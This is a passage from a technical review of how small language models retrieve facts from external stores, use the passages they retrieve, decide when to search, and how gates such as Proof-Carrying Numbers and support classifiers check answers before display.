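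In the experiment, Zhao and colleagues knew which entries to delete. In a database with 8.5 million relation names, the same fact could easily appear under "Birth Date", "Born" and "Date of Birth". Deleting one entry would leave the others, which the similarity search is designed to find.

### Choosing what to hand over

Some facts aren't worth looking up. For example, the annotator requested the prefecture containing "Kagoshima District, Kagoshima", although the name already includes the answer, Kagoshima Prefecture. Zhao and colleagues ranked lookups by how much they reduced the loss, then trained 176-million-parameter models with different shares of the lookups. FActScore was 10.1% with no lookups, 26.1% with the most useful half and 30.6% with all of them, so the most useful half gave more than three-quarters of the gain.

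*LaCy* (Ujváry, Béthune and colleagues, 2026) argues that loss alone isn't enough to decide which tokens a small model should hand over. If a text reads "Entre Campos station is part of the Yellow line" and the model predicts "metro" after "the", the loss may be high even though the station is indeed part of the metro. If the model continues "Mozart was born in" with "Vienna" instead of "Salzburg", the loss is also high, but the statement is false.

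They call a guess acceptable if it is consistent with the original text and keeps its meaning, so a true guess that changes the meaning is unacceptable. To see how acceptability relates to loss, they had a large model judge a 1.3-billion-parameter model's guesses at about 44,000 positions in Wikipedia text. When the loss was high, wrong guesses at names, dates and other factual tokens were often unacceptable, while wrong guesses at other tokens were acceptable much more often.

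LaCy combines the two signals. A grammar program called spaCy, with some added rules, flags about 25% of tokens as factual. It flags only the first mention of a name or date, since the model can copy later mentions from the text. Of the flagged tokens, the 60% with the highest loss become calls for help, which is 15% of all tokens. The training loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[ c_i \log p_i(\text{call}) + (1 - c_i) \log p_i(x_i) \right]$$

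where $c_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is due for a call and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ is the model's prediction given the text before it. The second probability leaves the call marker out of the options. An LMLM gets no training signal on the value it looks up, whereas a LaCy model learns to predict the call in the value's place. The labelling runs on ordinary processors, so it is much cheaper than having a language model annotate the corpus.

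When a LaCy model calls, a larger model reads the text so far and writes the next token. Ujváry and colleagues trained a 334-million-parameter model on the Wikipedia data that Zhao and colleagues had used and paired it with the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. With calls limited to 22% of tokens, they report a FActScore 6.88% higher than that of a model that never calls. LaCy also did better than training on loss alone or on the annotations from the LMLM work. With calls switched off, it answered the fewest factual questions of the methods they compared, as one would hope if the facts had stayed out of its weights.

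LaCy also reports that the pair beats Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. But the partner scored 34.2% on its own, slightly above the 34.0% that Zhao and colleagues measured for Llama 2, so the result is little evidence of what the small model adds. The facts have only moved into the partner's weights, where they are hard to edit or trace to a source. LaCy is best read as evidence about when a model should ask for help, and it leaves the question of whom to ask to other researchers.

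They also found that validation loss did not predict FActScore across the methods, which is another reason not to rely heavily on the perplexity results for LMLMs.

### Fixed relations, free text and a gated store

Three more recent systems change what goes into the store or how the model reaches it. *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) connects a model to an existing database. *CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which several of the LMLM researchers co-wrote, drops relation names. *Mixture-of-Memories* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) leaves an existing model unchanged and puts a gate in front of an editable store.

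| System | Contents of the store | Trigger for retrieval | Model sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| KARLA | Triplets from YAGO, a general database, or PrimeKG, a biomedical one | The model writes a token for one relation, then the subject's name | 0.6 to 8 billion |
| Co-LMLM | Short passages of text, each with a vector as its key and a link to its source document | The model writes a general "fact" token, and its internal state at that point serves as the query | 135 and 360 million |
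| Mixture-of-Memories | Question-and-answer pairs, alongside two trained memory networks | Every question triggers a search, and a gate accepts or rejects the result | 7 and 8 billion in the question-answering tests |

KARLA avoids the problem of 8.5 million relation names by using only 99 relations from YAGO. Each has its own token, so the model can't invent a relation that the database lacks, but adding a relation requires retraining. Crespin and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write about 37,000 paragraphs containing lookups, then fine-tuned Qwen3 models on them using low-rank adapters and a masked loss like the LMLM's. They replaced the result with a failure marker in 10% of the training lookups to teach the model to continue from memory.

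The smallest KARLA model answered 78.6% of the PopQA questions, against 16.4% for Qwen3 alone and 54.5% for a RAG system that put all the database's facts about the subject into the input. This is the three papers' clearest result on short questions. However, the model's "0.6 billion" label leaves out a second model, with 1.7 billion parameters, that identifies which entity a name refers to, and the researchers had already replaced ambiguous names in PopQA with exact Wikipedia titles.

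On biographies, RAG beats KARLA at three of the four model sizes, by 0.1 to 1.8 points, according to Crespin and colleagues' table, although their text says KARLA does better. KARLA's prompt also includes a short description of each entity. When the researchers removed the descriptions, the smallest model's FActScore fell from 53.0% to 24.5%, close to the 22.8% it scored without a database. Most of the gain on biographies therefore depends on the descriptions, which may help the model choose its lookups, as the paper suggests, or may contain some of the facts. The table also lists two LMLM results under the wrong model names. The 31.9% belongs to the 382-million-parameter model, not to a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters.

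KARLA usually gave the database's answer when the database contradicted the weights. Crespin and colleagues took 400 entities and replaced their facts with those of other entities, so that Paris might get London's population and area. The 4-billion-parameter model gave the database's answer 96.1% of the time, compared with 87.3% for RAG. The difference was largest for the best-known quarter of entities (95.6% compared with 77.8%), presumably because the weights stored their real facts more strongly. This supports the proposal's third premise, that the model uses what it finds, at least for lookups in a form it has trained on.

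Co-LMLM takes the opposite approach to relations. Some facts don't fit neatly into a triplet, so the store holds spans of text copied from documents: about 240 million from Wikipedia, or 2.2 billion once Feldman and colleagues added web pages. The model never writes out a request. It learns to form a query by matching its internal state at each fact with a question that the fact answers:

$$-\log \frac{\exp(f_i \cdot q_i / \tau)}{\sum_k \exp(f_i \cdot q_k / \tau)}$$

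Here $f_i$ is the model's vector at the point where the fact belongs, $q_i$ is its vector for the matching question, the sum runs over all the questions in the batch, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the formula separates good matches from poor ones. The term is small when $f_i$ is much closer to $q_i$ than to the vectors for the other questions. Feldman and colleagues average this term with the same term computed from questions to facts, then add the average to the masked loss.

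At 360 million parameters, Co-LMLM scored 34.2% on FActScore. Its control scored 10.0%, and an LMLM that Feldman and colleagues rebuilt on the same architecture scored 22.9%. The published LMLM had scored 31.9% at nearly the same size. If the published score is the fairer comparison, the improvement over the older design is 2.3 points rather than 11.3, although the two papers' set-ups aren't identical. Co-LMLM and the rebuilt LMLM tied on T-REx. The larger improvement was on short questions, with 31.4% against 15.6% on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test.

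Feldman and colleagues also report that a version of Co-LMLM trained on web pages scored 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified, a test of difficult factual questions. Its control scored 1.3%. That is a fairer comparison than the one they make with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored lower than Co-LMLM on the public leaderboard, because the benchmark is meant to measure what a model has in its weights and Co-LMLM had a database to consult. Forcing a lookup before each answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points, so the model often fails to look something up when it should.

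Mixture-of-Memories combines two memory networks with a separate store of questions and answers. The networks imitate a search over Wikipedia, and a small router sets how much weight they get for each token. Their knowledge is in trained weights, so it is no easier to edit than the original model's. New facts go into the store instead. A simple statistical model acts as the store's gate and estimates whether the retrieved answer is correct, using signals such as how similar the stored question is to the one asked and the probability the rest of the system assigns to the answer. If the gate accepts the answer, it gets 80% of the probability at each step, so the system copies it exactly.

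Across five question-answering tests, the average score rose from 32.1% to 37.1% with Mistral 7B and from 33.2% to 36.8% with Llama 3.1 8B. RAG averaged 33.4% with Mistral and 30.3% with Llama. But RAG searched Wikipedia, while the store held questions and answers from the benchmarks' own training sets, which resemble the test questions much more closely than Wikipedia does.

Lu and colleagues then wrote 200 facts that each model had got wrong into an empty store. Accuracy on those questions rose from 0.5% to 100% for Llama and 99.5% for Mistral. They asked each question in exactly the stored wording, and they note that this tests whether the system can read a fact back, not whether it can handle a rephrased question. They also warn that a larger store would produce more wrong matches.

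### Errors that get past the lookup

None of these systems is fail-closed. When a lookup fails, an LMLM, a KARLA model and Mixture-of-Memories keep generating text, and Co-LMLM takes the nearest entry. Successful lookups can also go wrong in three places.

A database entry may be wrong because an annotator misread a sentence or Wikipedia was mistaken, and the systems have no independent source to check it against. KARLA's 96.1% result shows that it would reliably pass on such an error, since all of those answers were supported by the database and most would be false in the real world. Letting the model's memory overrule the database would not be a safe remedy. The model's memory was wrong about all 200 facts that Lu and colleagues added, so a gate that gave memory priority would have blocked the corrections.

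The search may also return the wrong entry. Zhao and colleagues inspected 50 of their T-REx lookups by hand and found that 64% were exact matches. Most of the others failed because the statement gave too little context or the database had no such entry. In Co-LMLM, wrong retrievals caused most of the errors on PopQA, and far fewer came from the model misusing a correct result. Mixture-of-Memories made this kind of mistake only once in 400 questions that the models had answered correctly before. Llama had correctly given 2017 as the release year of the film *Call Me by Your Name*, but the gate accepted an entry meant for another question, and the answer became "May 11, 2018".

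Finally, the model can write a false sentence around the value it receives. Zhao and colleagues print two biographies of the Japanese footballer Ko Itakura, written by LMLMs of different sizes. In both, a lookup for his debut date returned June 17, 2019. The smaller model wrote that he debuted that day in a friendly against Uruguay, and the larger model wrote that he debuted against Chile at the Copa América. At least one of these claims is false, although both biographies give the returned date. The larger model also looked up which manager had made Itakura a regular player, received "Japan national team", and wrote "Shinji Ono", a name that none of its lookups had returned. A check that only compared returned values with the text could catch this mismatch, but it would pass the date in both biographies.

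## Whether small models use the text they retrieve

KARLA's models nearly always gave the database's answer, but they had trained on lookups in a fixed format. In most RAG systems, an ordinary chat model has to find the answer in prose. The search can miss every passage that has the answer, or the model may fail to use one that the search finds. The added passages can also lead the model to a wrong answer when it could have answered correctly from its weights.

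An overall accuracy score combines these failures, although each needs a different remedy. For example, a better search engine mainly helps with missing passages. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) reports an experiment designed to separate the failures, and the results seem to count against premise 3, that the model uses what it finds.

### Pandey's experiment

Pandey tested five chat models: SmolLM2 (360 million parameters), Qwen2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Half of the 1,000 questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and half from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The search covered 500,000 passages of about 100 words each, roughly 2% of English Wikipedia.

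To remove the effect of search quality, Pandey put a passage containing the exact text of the reference answer at the top of the results. The collection had such a passage for 756 of the questions. To detect when passages made a model miss a question it could already answer, Pandey first asked each model every question without passages. A question counted as known if the model's answer exactly matched the reference answer and as unknown otherwise, so each model has its own split. The table shows how often the Qwen and SmolLM2 models answered the 756 questions correctly with passages.

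| Model | Unknown, ordinary search (%) | Unknown, guaranteed passage (%) | Known, ordinary search (%) | Known, guaranteed passage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 million | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 4.6 | 10.0 | 36.0 | 43.0 |
| 3 billion | 6.2 | 12.8 | 46.4 | 54.4 |
| 7 billion | 8.0 | 14.6 | 48.8 | 58.4 |

Even when the text it was given always contained the answer string, the 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it couldn't answer alone. It also kept only 58.4% of the answers it had got right alone. The smallest model had answered just 11 questions correctly alone, so its zeros on those questions mean little. Pandey didn't test Llama with passages guaranteed to contain the answer. On 200 Natural Questions items, ordinary search lowered Llama's score from 24.0% to 17.5%.

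The overall effect of retrieval depends on how the gains and losses balance:

$$\Delta = p_{\text{unknown}} \times \text{gain} - p_{\text{known}} \times \text{loss}$$

Without retrieval, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 18.5% of the 1,000 questions correctly. Ordinary search lowered its accuracy on those questions by 51.2 points and raised it on the rest by 8.0 points, for a net change of 0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2, or about −3 points. With passages guaranteed to contain the answer, the same calculation gives a net gain of 4.2 points.

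These sums mix two sets of questions, because the 18.5% comes from all 1,000 and the gains and losses come from the 756. Pandey's percentages, and the total of 2,588 wrong answers with guaranteed passages, fit a split of 166 known and 590 unknown questions for this model. If that split is right, the model answered 166 questions correctly without retrieval, 128 with ordinary search and 183 with guaranteed passages. Ordinary search therefore lowered its score by about 5 percentage points, and guaranteed passages raised it by only about 2.

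Ordinary search does harm partly because it often misses the answer. The answer string appeared in the top five results for only 24.5% of the 1,000 questions. (The paper reports 16.3%, apparently because it averages in a third set of questions, on which the search found nothing.) But a pilot test with the 3-billion-parameter model suggests that passages can do harm even when the search succeeds. The search found the answer string for about 70 of the 200 questions, and the model answered 37.1% of those correctly without passages and 27.1% with them. A prompt that allowed the model to ignore the passages barely helped.

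### What counts as a failure

Exact-match scoring can mark a correct answer wrong because it is wordy. When asked when the Eiffel Tower was built, the 3-billion-parameter model wrote that construction ran between 1887 and 1889, and it got no credit because the reference answer was "1889". When Pandey accepted answers like this, the largest Qwen model's score on unknown questions rose from 14.6% to about 21%. Passages may also make models wordier, since the Eiffel Tower answer began with "According to the context". If so, some of the known answers counted as "lost" are still there, inside longer sentences. Pandey gives no relaxed score for known questions, so it's hard to say how many.

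A passage can also contain the answer string without answering the question. For example, one HotpotQA question asks which team Joe Buck's father broadcast for. A passage about the St. Louis Cardinals would contain the right string but might not mention Joe Buck or his father. When Pandey removed the lowest-scoring 15% of the guaranteed passages, the results changed by at most one point, which suggests that the worst matches didn't cause the poor results.

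The choice of passages may still have mattered. Ordinary search found the answer string for fewer than half of the 756 questions, even in its top twenty results. Yet the 7-billion-parameter model scored 8.0% on unknown questions with ordinary search, more than half its score when every question had a passage containing the string. Passages that a search engine chooses for relevance may be easier to use than passages chosen because they contain the answer string.

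This matters for the refusals too, which made up 24% of that model's failures. In one of Pandey's examples, the 3-billion-parameter model responded that it could not determine from the context who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*. If the passage named Andrew Lloyd Webber but didn't connect him with the music, declining was correct. Most failures were worse. An automatic classifier found that in 61% of them, the 7-billion-parameter model's answer had no meaningful overlap with the passage.

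The split between known and unknown questions also exaggerates the losses somewhat. A question counted as known after one correct answer, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. Almost any change to the prompt would lose some lucky guesses and gain others. The net effect is more trustworthy because it counts gains as well as losses.

Pandey ran the Qwen and SmolLM2 models with their weights rounded to 4 bits. Llama ran at 16 bits and also did worse with ordinary search, which suggests that rounding doesn't fully explain the worse results. But that test can't distinguish between a model using the retrieved text poorly and the search returning poor text.

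### Better results without special training

Song, Zhuang and Shi (2026), in *LMMR*, also used 4-bit chat models with no training for the task, and got much higher scores. They tested eight models of 0.8 to 4 billion parameters on 7,405 HotpotQA questions. For each question, a small ranking model they had trained selected up to 400 tokens of text from a pool of 30 paragraphs. Exact match ranged from 21.0% to 57.2%. Qwen3.5 with 2 billion parameters scored 46.0%, while Pandey's 7-billion-parameter model got 24% of questions right (183 of 756) with guaranteed passages.

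Newer models and better passages seem to be more likely reasons than the trained ranking model. The ranking model is not the main reason, since a simpler search method still gave the 2-billion-parameter model 43.4%. In 93% of cases, the selected text covered the sources that HotpotQA's annotators marked as supporting the answer, which is a much stronger condition than containing a string.

Even so, reading remained a bigger problem than search. For the 2-billion-parameter model, Song and colleagues attributed errors on 8.4% of the questions to a missing source and on 22.0% to the model's answer. They didn't test the models without passages, so their results don't show whether the passages caused errors on questions the models would otherwise have answered correctly.

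The results in *Models for minimalist RAG* (Subramanian, Gungor and Elango, 2026) contrast even more sharply with Pandey's. With context, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters scored 51.4% on Natural Questions, while Pandey's 4-bit version of that model got about 14% of Pandey's mixed set right with guaranteed passages. However, Pythia, an older 1-billion-parameter model with no chat training, scored 66.9% on the same test as Qwen2.5. That is suspiciously high, so the test was probably easy or the scoring generous.

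### Small models trained to read

In *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources* (2025), Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues trained two Pleias-RAG models, with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters, on 3.1 million synthetic retrieval examples. For each example, they picked a passage, had a version of Google's Gemma 3 write a question that the passage could answer, and ran a keyword search for other passages. Another version of Gemma then wrote a reasoned answer with quotations. In about 5% of the examples, they swapped in an unrelated question to teach the models to decline to answer.

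In the developers' evaluation, both Pleias models beat other models under 4 billion parameters on HotpotQA and were competitive with several models of 4 to 8 billion. Of the 864 questions that both Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B failed, the 350-million-parameter Pleias model fully or partly solved 407. Pandey's 360-million-parameter model got nothing right when given passages, and Pandey concluded that RAG doesn't work at all below about 1 billion parameters. Gemma generated the Pleias training data and also judged the answers, so the evaluation may have been somewhat generous, but the result is still strong evidence against Pandey's conclusion.

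The Pleias models were worse at declining to answer. When the developers asked who Magnus Carlsen's wife was and supplied passages that never mentioned her, the model gave general biographical details about the chess player instead.

Training can also make a model's answers more faithful to the retrieved passages but less correct. Subramanian and colleagues at Amazon applied reinforcement learning to a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, rewarding answers whose wording overlapped with a reference answer. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the model's score for faithfulness to the passages rose from 0.639 to 0.681, but its score for correctness fell from 0.636 to 0.541. The trained model cited passages in 42.4% of its responses, but the paper reports that only 38.8% of its direct quotations were accurate. Increasing the number of passages from five to ten reduced its average score from 0.654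 to 0.466, so extra text could still make its answers much worse.

### Humains-Junior

In *Humains-Junior*, Yaron, Bystritsky and Yaron (2025) make the boldest claim for a small model, that their 3.8-billion-parameter model matches GPT-4o on FACTS Grounding. This benchmark supplies a document of up to 32,000 tokens and asks for a long answer based only on that document. On the first 500 public questions, Humains-Junior scored 72.7% and GPT-4o scored 73.5%. The models did not have to search for the document, so these scores do not measure retrieval.

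Humains-Junior's developers ran this evaluation, and the comparison favoured their model. They gave it, but not GPT-4o, a prompt they call a scaffold, which made it analyse the question and the document before answering. With a scaffold, GPT-4o scored 85.3% on the first 100 questions.

The near-tie also comes from averaging three judges that disagreed sharply. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave GPT-4o 87.8% and Humains-Junior 75.2%. GPT-4o gave itself 69.0% and Humains-Junior 77.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the two almost equally. Yaron and colleagues say the judges' biases cancel out, but they have no independent standard to check this against.

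Their comparison with the original model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, is more informative.

| Version of the 3.8-billion-parameter model | Score on 500 questions (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 55.0 |
| Original model with the scaffold | 58.5 |
| Fine-tuned model | 55.0 |
| Fine-tuned model with the scaffold | 72.7 |

The fine-tuning used 300 million tokens of conversations from customer support and similar services, in which larger models had used the scaffold. The developers say the data contained no FACTS questions or similar tasks. Fine-tuning made no difference without the scaffold, so the model probably learned to follow a reading procedure rather than facts that helped with the questions.

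One question was about the best co-sleeper for a new baby. The supplied review described ten cribs without naming an overall winner. Without the scaffold, the fine-tuned model recommended one of them as the best, and all three judges failed the answer. With the scaffold, the model noted that the review named no overall winner and explained how to choose, and all three judges passed that answer.

FACTS measures whether the supplied document supports an answer, not whether the answer is true. The scaffold includes an instruction to follow the document even when it contradicts well-established facts, and Yaron and colleagues warn that whoever supplies the documents has to check them.

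### A limit of size or of training?

The low scores Pandey reported probably have more to do with training and test design than with model size. Phi-3.5-mini gained 17.7 points with no change in size. In Song and colleagues' test, two models with 3 billion parameters, SmolLM3 and Granite 4.0 Micro, scored 21.0% and 53.8%. That gap is larger than the one between the Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 billion parameters (35.8%) and 4 billion (57.2%). SmolLM3 may have scored low partly because its answers were wordy, since it scored 40.5% on a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words.

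Model size still matters, as the Qwen3.5 scores show. *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved small models that ran their own searches, but they still performed much worse than larger models with the same kind of training. Pandey suggests that reliable use of passages may require more than 7 billion parameters. The Qwen3.5 results make this doubtful, although its 57.2% score includes questions it could have answered without the passages.

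There is much less evidence on whether training stops retrieved text from displacing answers a model could already give. None of the studies of models trained to use retrieved text reports separate results for the questions a model could answer without it, so they don't show that training prevents the losses Pandey found. Someone could test this by training one of Pandey's models to use retrieved text and then repeating the experiment on the same questions.

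A designer can also avoid the reading problem by having the system work out the answer in advance, so that the model only has to report it. In the tests reported in *Noēsis* (2026), a 2-billion-parameter model reached factual parity with this design. This works for a growth rate in a database, but it can't replace reading when the answer has to come from several documents.

### Deciding when to search

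A model that searched only when it needed to could keep the answers it already knew, but small models are far from perfect at deciding when to search. With perfect decisions about when to search, and ordinary search, Pandey's 7-billion-parameter model would have answered 28.2% of the 756 questions correctly, compared with 22.0% without retrieval and 16.9% when it always retrieved.

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how often four models called a tool when they needed one. They asked each model every question ten times without tools and counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once. They then offered a search tool for 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability, and a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems. The table converts their counts into missed calls as a share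 of the questions that needed a tool, and needless calls as a share of those that didn't.

| Model | Missed searches (%) | Needless searches (%) | Missed calculator calls (%) | Needless calculator calls (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 74 | 17 | 75 | 31 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 60 | 34 | 70 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 57 | 21 | 74 | 14 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 68 | 18 | 24 | 45 |

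All four models failed to make more than half of the searches they needed. A search counted as needed even if the model was right nine times out of ten without it, and searching would not always have supplied the right answer. Even so, these miss rates are high for a system that relies on the model to start searches.

Cheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. The classifiers could often predict whether a tool was necessary, though less reliably for TruthfulQA than for arithmetic. Most of the bad decisions came from a mismatch between this internal signal and what the model did. This suggests that the models already contain much of the information needed for better decisions, and training might teach them to use it.

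Changing the prompt doesn't seem to be enough to fix tool overuse. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that prompts discouraging tool use also suppressed calls on hard tasks that needed them. Larger models also overuse tools. On 750 easy tasks, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters made 1,482 calls, while Qwen3 with 1.7 billion made 864. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found both wasted and missed calls even with GPT-5.5, a much larger model.

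Developers need to measure both needless tool calls and missed ones. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) tested small models on prompts that mentioned something related to a tool but didn't require it, and the mention alone often triggered a call. One model made no needless calls, but only because it made just one call across all 238 prompts.

The same problem appears in training. *HiPRAG* (2025) used reinforcement learning to penalise a 3-billion-parameter model for bad search decisions. When the penalty covered only needless searches, their rate was 4.9%, but the rate of missed searches appears to have been about 53%. When it covered only missed searches, their rate was about 17%, and the rate of needless searches rose only to 6.6%. Accuracy was also higher, at 63.3% against 58.8%, so missed searches clearly harmed this model's accuracy more than needless ones did.

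Better training can reduce searches without lowering accuracy. *SAAS* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model made 40.2% fewer searches than one trained with HiPRAG, while its average accuracy rose from 43.6% to 45.8%. But missed searches are hard to reduce. In *MetaRAG* (2026), a method designed to align searching with what the model knows reduced them only from 35.6% to 30.1%, according to an outside judge that counted clear cases.

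The right number of searches also depends on the model. In *AutoSearch* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model kept improving with each additional search in the range tested, while larger models peaked after two or three and then got worse. A limit tuned on a large model could therefore stop a small one too early.

Forcing a lookup before every answer is the simplest alternative, and it raised Co-LMLM's scores. The same rule lowered the score of Pandey's 7-billion-parameter model by about 5 points, so it makes more sense for models trained to use what they retrieve.

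## Gates that check an answer before it is shown

A small model can have the right passage in its input and still write something else, so the proposal depends on premise 4, that a gate catches the remaining errors. Larger models need checking too. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites figures from the company Vectara for October 2026, when the newest models from four leading developers had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarising a document they were given.

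Gates differ in what they check, what they compare it with, what counts as a pass, and what happens to a statement that fails. The table shows four common kinds.

| Gate | What it checks | Compared with | Rule for passing | Usual result of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | A number or quotation | A database record or stored text | The two are equal, perhaps after rounding | No mark, or a warning |
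| Support classifier | A sentence | A supplied document | A trained model's score is above a cut-off | Designer's choice |
| Language-model judge with search | A claim | Pages that the judge finds | The judge's verdict | Designer's choice |
| Conformal threshold | Every claim in an answer | A reference text, by way of a score | The score is above a cut-off set from labelled examples | The system deletes the claim |

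A conformal threshold needs something to produce the scores, so designers often combine it with a classifier or a judge.

### How Proof-Carrying Numbers works

Proof-Carrying Numbers, the protocol that Solatorio published in September 2025, is a gate of the exact-matching kind. It works in four steps.

1. **Record.** The retrieval program returns a record with an identifier, an indicator, a country, a year, a value, a unit and details such as the dataset version.
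2. **Tag.** The model writes its answer and wraps each number it took from a record in a tag that holds the record's identifier.
3. **Match.** A separate program finds the record, converts the number to the record's unit and applies a matching policy.
4. **Display.** The interface adds a mark to the numbers that passed. The model has no part in this step.

A policy is a list of permitted rules, and a number passes if it satisfies any of them. Here $\hat{v}$ is the model's number and $v^*$ is the value in the record.

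| Rule | Condition |
|---|---|
| Exact | $\hat{v} = v^*$ |
| Rounded to $d$ decimal places | $\text{round}_d(\hat{v}) = \text{round}_d(v^*)$ |
| Alias | $\hat{v} \cdot s = v^*$ for an approved scale $s$, such as 1,000 for "thousand" |
| Tolerance | $\lvert\hat{v} - v^*\rvert \leq \max(\delta, \rho\lvert v^*\rvert)$, and the text includes an approved word such as "about" |

In the last rule, $\delta$ is a fixed margin and $\rho$ is a proportion of the value. With a fixed margin of 0.5, both "about 6%" and "about 5.3%" would pass a check against 5.7%.

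Solatorio gives 6% growth as an example of an error when the official figure is 5.7%, but later in the same paper 6% passes under a policy of rounding to whole numbers. Both judgments can be reasonable, because 6% is accurate enough for some purposes and too rough for others. Readers therefore learn little from the word "verified" unless they know the policy.

The rounding rule is also looser than it looks, because it rounds both numbers. Under whole-number rounding, a tagged 6.4 passes against a recorded 5.7, since both round to 6. A better rule might round only the record, to as many decimal places as the model wrote. For a record of 5.69, that would accept 6, 5.7 and 5.69 and reject 5.6 and 6.4.

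Solatorio proves several properties of the protocol. Soundness means that if a number has the mark, some record matches it under the policy. Completeness means that a tagged number that matches its record always gets the mark. The fail-closed property means that a number never gets the mark if it has no tag, if its tag refers to a record that doesn't exist, or if the comparison fails. The proofs are a few lines long because these properties follow almost directly from how the program works. The properties hold for any model, however small or unreliable, which is the main attraction of this kind of gate.

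Putting the check in the display layer also prevents a model from getting the mark by writing "verified" or a tick in its answer. But a typed tick could still mislead a reader unless the interface removes it.

Loosening a policy never takes a mark away if the new policy keeps all the old rules and adds new ones. But replacing one-decimal rounding with whole-number rounding can take a mark away. For example, 5.46 and 5.54 both round to 5.5 at one decimal place, but to the nearest whole number, one rounds to 5 and the other to 6.

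### What a verified mark leaves open

The invented sentences below show how much can still go wrong under a policy of rounding to one decimal place.

| Sentence | Mark | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "The economy grew by 5.7% in 2025", tagged with the 2024 record | Verified | The figure is for the wrong year |
| "The economy grew by 6.1% in 2024", without a tag | None | The figure is wrong, and a reader may not notice the missing mark |
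| "The economy shrank by 5.7% in 2024" | Verified | The wording around the number is false |
| "The economy grew by 5.7% in 2024", in reply to a question about how the year ended | Verified | The answer leaves out the slower fourth quarter, at 5.3% |
| "The economy grew by 5.6% in 2024", from a database that missed the revision | Verified | The source is out of date |

A wrong year is probably the easiest of these errors to fix. The record already contains the year, but the matching rules use only the value. Solatorio's interface can show a record's details when the reader hovers over the mark, so an attentive reader could notice the mismatch. A designer could also have the program insert the country, year and value together, which would give the model fewer chances to make an error.

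Untagged numbers are harder to handle because the gate depends on the model to write the tags. Solatorio says models tagged reasonably well in early experiments after prompting or light fine-tuning, but gives no figures. If a small model often omitted the tags, its answers would contain many correct but unmarked numbers, and readers might learn to ignore the missing marks. The protocol also doesn't yet cover ratios, totals or other values the model calculates from several records.

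Catching the false wording and the omission requires a gate that reads sentences. An omission is still hard to catch by checking one statement at a time, because every statement in the answer can be true.

Checking an answer against a source cannot reveal an error in the source. Solatorio describes an extension that uses cryptographic signatures to show that a record came from a particular provider and that nobody has altered it. A valid signature would prove that 5.6% was the agency's figure, but not that the agency had measured growth correctly.

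### A verdict for statements that nobody could check

If a database is offline, a fail-closed gate has to withhold its mark even from a correct figure. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a separate verdict for this case. A check can return "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable", and it defaults to "unverifiable" if it doesn't finish within a declared time. A claim of 5.3% growth would be rejected if the database returned 5.7%, but unverifiable if the database didn't respond.

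A rejected answer is evidence that the model made a mistake, while an unverifiable one is evidence only that the check could not be completed. A developer who counted both as errors would overestimate the model's error rate whenever the database went down.

Pramāṇa, named after the Sanskrit term for the means of valid knowledge, is a format for attaching a checkable record to each claim. The record labels the claim as a measurement, a citation, an inference or an analogy, and each type has its own check. For a citation, the checking program fetches the source again and looks for the quoted words. It also compares a digital fingerprint of the text with one saved when the model first retrieved it, and must reject the claim if the two differ.

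That rule exposes tampering, but it also penalises legitimate revisions. If a model quoted 5.6% correctly in February 2025 and the agency then edited the page, even just to fix a spelling mistake, the citation would fail. Marking such a citation "unverifiable" would seem fairer.

"Verified" can also mean very little in this system. If an analogy's record leaves out the expected similarity score, the analogy passes with no minimum similarity, and Kadaboina advises regulated users to require that score. The format also doesn't stop someone from citing false text they put on their own web page. Kadaboina used a program to check 38,563 possible states of the protocol and found no violations, but the rules it tested concern record-keeping, such as never both suppressing and showing a claim.

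### Classifiers that judge support

A program can't check most sentences by matching a number, so a gate can use a support classifier, which scores whether a document supports a sentence. *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced one with 770 million parameters that matched GPT-4, then a leading model, at 1/400 of the cost.

The classifier's training data combined 14,000 synthetic examples with 21,000 from an existing dataset. For the synthetic examples, GPT-4 wrote pairs of sentences that supported a fact only when read together, then wrote some documents containing both sentences and others containing only one. The classifier therefore had to learn to combine evidence from different parts of a document.

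MiniCheck doesn't distinguish between a sentence that a document contradicts and one that the document doesn't address. When given several documents, it passes a sentence that any one of them supports. If one document gives growth as 5.6% and another gives 5.7%, both figures would pass.

The usual test for these classifiers is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of statements that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The score is balanced accuracy:

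$$\text{BAcc} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

The first fraction is the share of supported statements that the classifier passes, and the second is the share of unsupported statements that it stops. Random guessing scores 50%. The MiniCheck-7B score below comes from *HalluGuard* (2025), and the others come from Hobbs and Hinson, who last checked the public leaderboard on 15 November 2026.

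| Checker | Parameters | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-7B | 7 billion | 77.4 |
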